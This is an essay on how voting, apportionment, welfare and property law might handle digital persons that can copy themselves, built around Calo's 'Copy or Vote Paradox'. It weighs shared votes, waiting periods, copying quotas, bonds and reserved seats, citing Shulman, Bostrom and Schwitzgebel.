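Even if a court recognised one digital system as a person and settled where that person began and ended, the person could still copy itself. In *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, the law professor Ryan Calo (2015) imagines that a machine announces it has become self-aware and nobody can prove it wrong. It has read *Skinner v. Oklahoma*, a 1942 case in which the Supreme Court called the right to have children "one of the basic civil rights of man", and it claims that right. Copying is the only way it knows to reproduce. Its copies then ask to count towards seats in Congress, and later to vote. Calo thinks that granting the rights to reproduce and to vote to beings that can copy themselves without limit would overwhelm the system of government, so lawmakers would have to take one away, a problem he calls the "Copy or Vote Paradox".

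Calo offered no solution. In 2015 he saw little prospect of humanlike machines, and he used the paradox to explain why he left them out of the rest of the article. He complained that scholars who did imagine such machines picked one manageable question, such as whether anyone may switch the machine off, and ignored the others. But lawmakers would not have to abolish either the right to copy or the right to vote. They could ration copying or give each copy's vote less weight.

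### Seats before votes

In Calo's story the copies ask to count before they ask to vote, and counting alone would be enough to move power between states. Suppose the 2020 census had included 100 million digital persons in Virginia, which has one of the world's largest clusters of data centres. Virginia's apportionment population would have risen from about 8.65 million to 108.65 million, and the national total from 331.1 million to 431.1 million. By simple proportion, Virginia's seats would have been:

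435 × 108.65 ÷ 431.1 = 109.6

| State | Actual seats | Seats with 100 million digital persons in Virginia |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | 11 | 110 |
| California | 52 | 40 |
| Texas | 38 | 29 |
| New York | 26 | 20 |
| Minnesota | 8 | 6 |

If the digital persons could not vote, Virginia's human voters would elect all 110 members. Each human resident of Virginia would then have about 12.6 times as much representation as a resident of another state. Under the three-fifths clause, the equivalent figure for a state with two enslaved people for every three free ones was 1.4.

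The other states would together lose 99 seats without losing any residents, so they would have a strong reason to create digital persons of their own. If they all created about a dozen for each human resident, as Virginia had, every state would have spent heavily on computers and the seats would be divided roughly as they were at the start.

### Elections and the basic income

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that people can copy software as fast as they can supply the hardware, and can keep building hardware as long as the new minds earn enough to pay for it. A digital population could therefore grow as much in a few years as a human population would in centuries. If digital minds could vote, then once they were the great majority they could gain political control without cheating, because ordinary democratic principles would entitle them to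 it. They would then control taxes, welfare payments and the rules of property.

Public money could run out even if the copies never voted. Some people propose a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, for a time when AI has taken most jobs. Suppose a government pays $12,000 a year to each of 300 million people, at a cost of $3.6 trillion. If a million digital persons then qualify and their number doubles every month, there will be 4.1 billion of them after a year. The same budget would then pay everyone about $820 a year, which might keep a program running but is too little for a human to live on.

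Humans would do even worse if the government spent each dollar where it would sustain the most life. In one of Shulman and Bostrom's illustrations, the energy that sustains a human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, or 120 times as much life. They conclude that avoiding this outcome would take some combination of limits on copying and unequal treatment in favour of humans.

Bostrom and Shulman's later *Propositions* argues that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either change one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. If digital minds are persons, denying them the vote would itself change that principle. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar add that the principle has always assumed that persons are separate and easy to count, as humans nearly always are.

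Suppose a city holds a referendum on letting a data centre expand, and its human voters reject the plan by 5,200 to 4,800. Ada, a digital citizen, supports the plan. With no restrictions, Ada could make 400 copies of itself, and their 401 votes would pass the plan by 5,201 to 5,200.

### One vote among all the copies

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who makes duplicates might have to share a vote with them. They argue that if people could produce exact adult copies of themselves, countries would surely change their constitutions so that elections did not go to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones". Under this rule, Ada and the 400 copies share one vote, 1/401 each, and the plan fails by 5,200 to 4,801. Copying adds no voting power, however cheap it becomes, and no official has to ask why Ada did it.

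The nearest precedent is England's 1695 limit of one vote per property. But a copy, unlike a field, may be a person with a life of its own, so a similar limit could be unjust to it. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, describes a being that splits into a thousand copies for a day's work and merges again the next day, keeping all their memories. One day, 200 of the copies never come back. If every copy has a full vote, the being can multiply its votes by splitting before each election and merging afterwards. If the copies share one vote, each of the 200 has only a thousandth of a vote for as long as it lives apart. They could pool their shares by merging again, but that would end their separate lives, which Schwitzgebel compares to a death sentence.

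Sharing one vote among copies also lets opponents weaken Ada's vote. If an opponent stole Ada's file and ran 999 copies, Ada would have only a thousandth of a vote. The thief could do the same to every digital citizen on the other side, whereas British landowners could not weaken a neighbour's vote by dividing the neighbour's land.

The city could let Ada keep a full vote and give the stolen copies none. But the copies did not ask the thief to make them, and each may remember being the original. Bostrom and Shulman say that pirating a digital mind can amount to kidnapping. If so, this rule would deny the vote to victims of a crime.

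### Waiting periods

Copies become less like one person as they lead separate lives, so a legislature might let each copy's share grow into a full vote over 18 years, the same time human children wait to vote. Ada would then have to make her copies 18 years before the referendum for each to have a full vote in it.

A waiting period deters people only if waiting is expensive, as it would have been for the Rajneesh commune. Ada could avoid the expense by saving 400 copies to a disk and starting them on the morning of the vote. The city could prevent this by counting only the time a copy spends running. At $10 a month, a figure Schwitzgebel uses as an illustration, running each copy for 18 years would cost $2,160, about seven times what the commune spent on each newcomer. The company that owned the data centre might still consider the total of $864,000 worth paying.

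The law would also have to define a year. Calo's *Keynote Address* (2018) asks whether an AI that wanted to be president would have to wait until it was 35, as the Constitution requires of humans. Schwitzgebel mentions minds that might live through a thousand subjective years in a day. If the law counted subjective years, such a mind would reach voting age in 26 minutes and could run for president after 50 minutes. If it counted calendar years, the mind would experience more than six million years before it could vote. Calendar time is the better choice, even though it would seem absurd to such a mind, because the delay is meant to stop an electorate from changing overnight, and the other voters live by the calendar.

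Any long wait to vote would effectively exclude many digital persons. Shulman and Bostrom expect businesses to delete older minds often and run newer, more productive ones on the same hardware. A mind that exists for a week would spend its whole life under the city's laws without ever voting on them.

### Quotas and bonds

Calo's other option is to limit copying. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a machine that lets people turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes. Any welfare system would soon go bankrupt, so governments would probably ration births by permit or make parents post a bond large enough to meet the child's needs. Shulman and Bostrom argue that if such limits would be acceptable for humans, similar ones may be acceptable for digital minds.

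A quota for each individual would not keep numbers down for long, because each copy would have a quota too. If every mind could make one copy a year, Ada's line would reach 512 after nine years, more than enough to win the referendum. The city would need to limit the total number of copies, and whoever issued the permits would have a large say in who the future voters were.

A bond covering ten years of running costs has a different weakness. At $1,200 a copy, the bond for 400 copies would tie up $480,000, which would not stop the company if the expansion is worth $50 million to it. To make the scheme unprofitable, the city would have to charge a nonrefundable fee of at least $125,000 a copy. Few digital persons who wanted just one descendant could pay that. A fee high enough to protect the election would limit reproduction mostly to the rich, and *Skinner* describes reproduction as a basic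 right.

A bond is more reliable than Madison's direct tax because the creator pays before the copy starts running, whereas Congress seldom levied the tax. The history of the slave trade is less encouraging for quotas. Congress banned the import of enslaved people from 1808, yet the enslaved population more than tripled between 1810 and 1860, mostly through births. A limit on exact copies would likewise leave other ways to make new minds. The comparison is inexact in one respect, because that growth took 50 years and software could match it in days.

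Enforcement would be intrusive. Bostrom and Shulman think a society with digital minds would have to be able to inspect even privately owned computers, partly to protect the minds inside from abuse. They suggest using a digital inspector that reports whether it found a crime and then forgets everything else. The city could inspect less if it cared only about the referendum, because a hidden copy cannot vote until it registers. But the registrar could not rely on personhood credentials that require someone to appear physically. The check would depend on records of who copied whom, which Ada's backers might keep themselves.

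### A fixed block of seats

A legislature could fix the number of seats that digital residents elect instead of controlling how many of them vote. Suppose the city council has ten members elected by humans and one by digital residents. Ada's copies might choose the eleventh member but could never win a second seat. But if the other ten split evenly, the eleventh member casts the deciding vote, and whoever runs the most copies chooses that member. Digital residents would therefore still compete for the seat by making copies.

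India's seat freeze had a similar gap, since districts within Nagaland could still gain from inflated counts. The freeze also made votes unequal, but only as fast as human populations changed. A digital population could grow much faster. If the number of digital residents in the city rose from a thousand to a million, each one's share of the reserved seat would shrink to a thousandth of its former size. Unlike a family in underrepresented Rajasthan, which could move to Kerala and vote there, digital residents would be limited to the reserved seat.

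Separate institutions would take the idea further. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar ask, without trying to answer, whether humans and artificial persons should live under one constitution or deal with each other as two peoples, and whether someone could choose to join the other side. Two peoples would still share an electricity supply, and someone would have to decide how to divide it.

A reserved share could also protect humans once they are the minority. Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways of dividing resources: all to humans, all to digital minds, or 0.01 percent to humans and the rest to digital minds. They think the third would satisfy both sides almost completely, because digital minds could make the economy so large. If it grew to 100,000 times its present size, 0.01 percent would be ten times everything humans have now. They think it would be difficult to keep digital minds from taking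 the humans' share later. India's frozen shares lasted only because parties that could have ended them chose not to.

### Property and contracts without votes

In most places, companies can own property and sue but cannot vote, and digital persons could have the same position. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a case for giving them rights that mainly require others to leave them alone, such as the rights to hold property, make contracts and sue humans who harm them. It also suggests a right humans have never needed, the right to leave certain conditions for good. An owner could then not reload a saved copy of someone who had objected to being reloaded.

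Under this arrangement, 400 copies would have no effect on the referendum. They also could not claim the basic income, since a right to own things does not include a right to be paid by the state. The census would have to leave digital persons out of the apportionment base, because otherwise Virginia's human voters would still get their 110 seats.

The arrangement may suit public opinion. In Caviola and Saad's survey of experts, *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), the median respondent expected half of citizens to support basic protection from harm for digital minds and 30 percent to support wider civil rights. Support for voting rights, which the question did not cover, would presumably be lower still.

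But property brings political influence. If a million digital workers each saved $5 a day, together they would save $1.8 billion a year, more than 400 times what the broadband industry spent on its net neutrality campaign. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that some rights could make it easier for digital people to take over, gradually or suddenly, because they would hold more power legitimately. In a Delaware town where companies can vote, digital people could also use their property to get votes.

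People without votes also depend on voters to leave their property alone. In the early twentieth century, immigrants from China and Japan could not become citizens, and in 1913 California barred them from owning farmland. Their American-born children were citizens and could vote as adults, which gave that generation some protection. Ada's copies would never get a vote, however many generations passed. Bradley and Saad would object even if nobody took anything from Ada, for the same reason they think it wrong to deny Emma a vote.

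### No standing at all

Lawmakers could avoid all this by deciding that software never counts, votes or owns anything, as the four states that have ruled out AI personhood have partly done. But they might be wrong about whether the software is a person. Schwitzgebel supposes a 15 percent chance that a system is a person. Deleting it to save $10 a month would then be like exposing a human to a 15 percent risk of death to pay for a film subscription. The risk would not average out over a million systems of the same design. Deleting them all would probably be harmless, but if one deletion killed a person, the others probably would too.

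Schwitzgebel considers and rejects a compromise that gives each such system 15 percent of a vote. Ada would need 2,666 copies instead of 400 to win the referendum, which is a small obstacle for software. And if the systems are persons, they deserve a full vote, and the law has made them second-class citizens. The fraction recalls the three-fifths clause, but it reflects doubt about what the systems are, while the delegates in 1787 were bargaining over power. The systems would also cast their fractional votes themselves, whereas enslaved people could not vote.

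The northern delegates who wanted to leave enslaved people out of the count were proposing something close to this rule, at least for apportioning seats. It would have deprived slaveholders of their extra power but done nothing for the people they enslaved. Gouverneur Morris had a better answer, which was to make enslaved people citizens and let them vote. That answer is not easily applied to digital populations, because a freed man would have added only one vote to Virginia's electorate, while a digital person might be copied into 400 voters before an election. The delegates also knew that enslaved people were people, whereas we don't know whether digital minds are.

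Schwitzgebel would rather avoid the choice. He and the philosopher Mara Garza propose that developers should not create systems whose claim to humanlike moral consideration is unclear. Developers should build either systems that fall well short of being persons or systems that everyone can recognise as persons, and treat them accordingly. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar agree that the real choice comes before a system is created, because in their view a legislature cannot cancel a person's claims by refusing to recognise them. They quote the *Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which goes further by opposing the design of systems "such that they deserve personhood".

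Such a policy would work if everyone followed it. Schwitzgebel doubts they would, because every large company and government would have to comply and the policy might rule out some of the most valuable AI projects.

### Minds designed to agree

Making copies share a vote would not stop a developer from gaining votes by training minds separately. The data centre's owner could train 400 minds this way, give them different names, memories and tastes, and make sure they all favour data centres. To apply the sharing rule to them, the registrar would have to decide how similar two voters' opinions can be before they have to share a vote, which would be a political test for voting.

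A city could instead give all the minds from one developer a single vote to share, much as Newark wanted to limit the owner of 31 companies to one vote. But if a company made a million minds for a million customers, each mind would have a millionth of a vote. That would be hard to justify if the minds were independent of the company by then.

A secret ballot makes hired voters harder to control, but it would not help here, because a mind designed to favour data centres would sincerely vote for them even in private.

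Shulman and Bostrom consider using the same technique to protect humans. Developers could design new minds to support human rights and property, perhaps creating enough of them to form a permanent majority. Many people would object to designing children's loyalties. Shulman and Bostrom reply that programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences, whereas parents can leave a child's genes alone. They also think a digital mind could hold such a preference without the guilt or inner conflict that an engineered child might feel.

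Both points are about fairness to the new mind. They don't address the danger to everyone else if a government allowed to manufacture voters loyal to humanity instead manufactures voters loyal to itself. The minds' own approval would be a weak check because, as Bostrom and Shulman say elsewhere, consent is an unreliable safeguard when someone has engineered it.

### Equal minds with unequal votes

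A mind that a developer trained from scratch has a full vote, while a copy of Ada with the same abilities and experiences has 1/401 of a vote. This difference seems to conflict with the Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination, which Shulman and Bostrom themselves put forward. It holds that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status even if they came into existence in different ways.

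One proposed test of a rule for digital minds is whether people would accept it for humans in the same circumstances. A rule that copies must share one vote passes if it also applies to humans who duplicate themselves, but for now it would burden only digital persons. Human parents do not give up part of their vote when a child turns 18, while a digital person that can reproduce only by copying would. The rule is easier to defend on the grounds that copies appear quickly and vote predictably, because neither is true of children. By that reasoning, a copy that was made slowly and had come to think for itself should have a full vote.

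Bostrom and Shulman also reply that equal moral status does not require equal treatment in every respect. A doctor may give a scarce treatment to a younger patient who would benefit more without thinking the older one matters less. They argue that the law might similarly limit the political power of copies made through illegal mass replication, to discourage people from making them and reduce the harm if they do.

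This reply makes their position consistent, but it covers only part of the problem. It assumes a law defining which copies are illegal, so it depends on a quota or something like it. It also places the burden on the copies rather than on whoever made them. American law has been reluctant to place such a burden on children. In *Plyler v. Doe* (1982), the Supreme Court held that Texas could not deny children free public schooling for being in the country illegally, stressing that they had not chosen to come. Because the case concerned schooling and the children had no right to vote, it supports protecting illegal copies from harm more clearly than it supports giving them ballots.

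Punishing the maker instead would often be fairer, but it may not work on digital minds. Bostrom and Shulman point out that some minds might sacrifice themselves for a cause, so a threat of prison or deletion would not deter them. If Ada cares only about the data centre, the city has to make sure the copies cannot win the vote.

Officials would still have to work out which minds were illegal copies. Wasco County officials could at least ask applicants where they lived and worked, but Ada and a copy made that morning would give the same answers to almost any question about their past.
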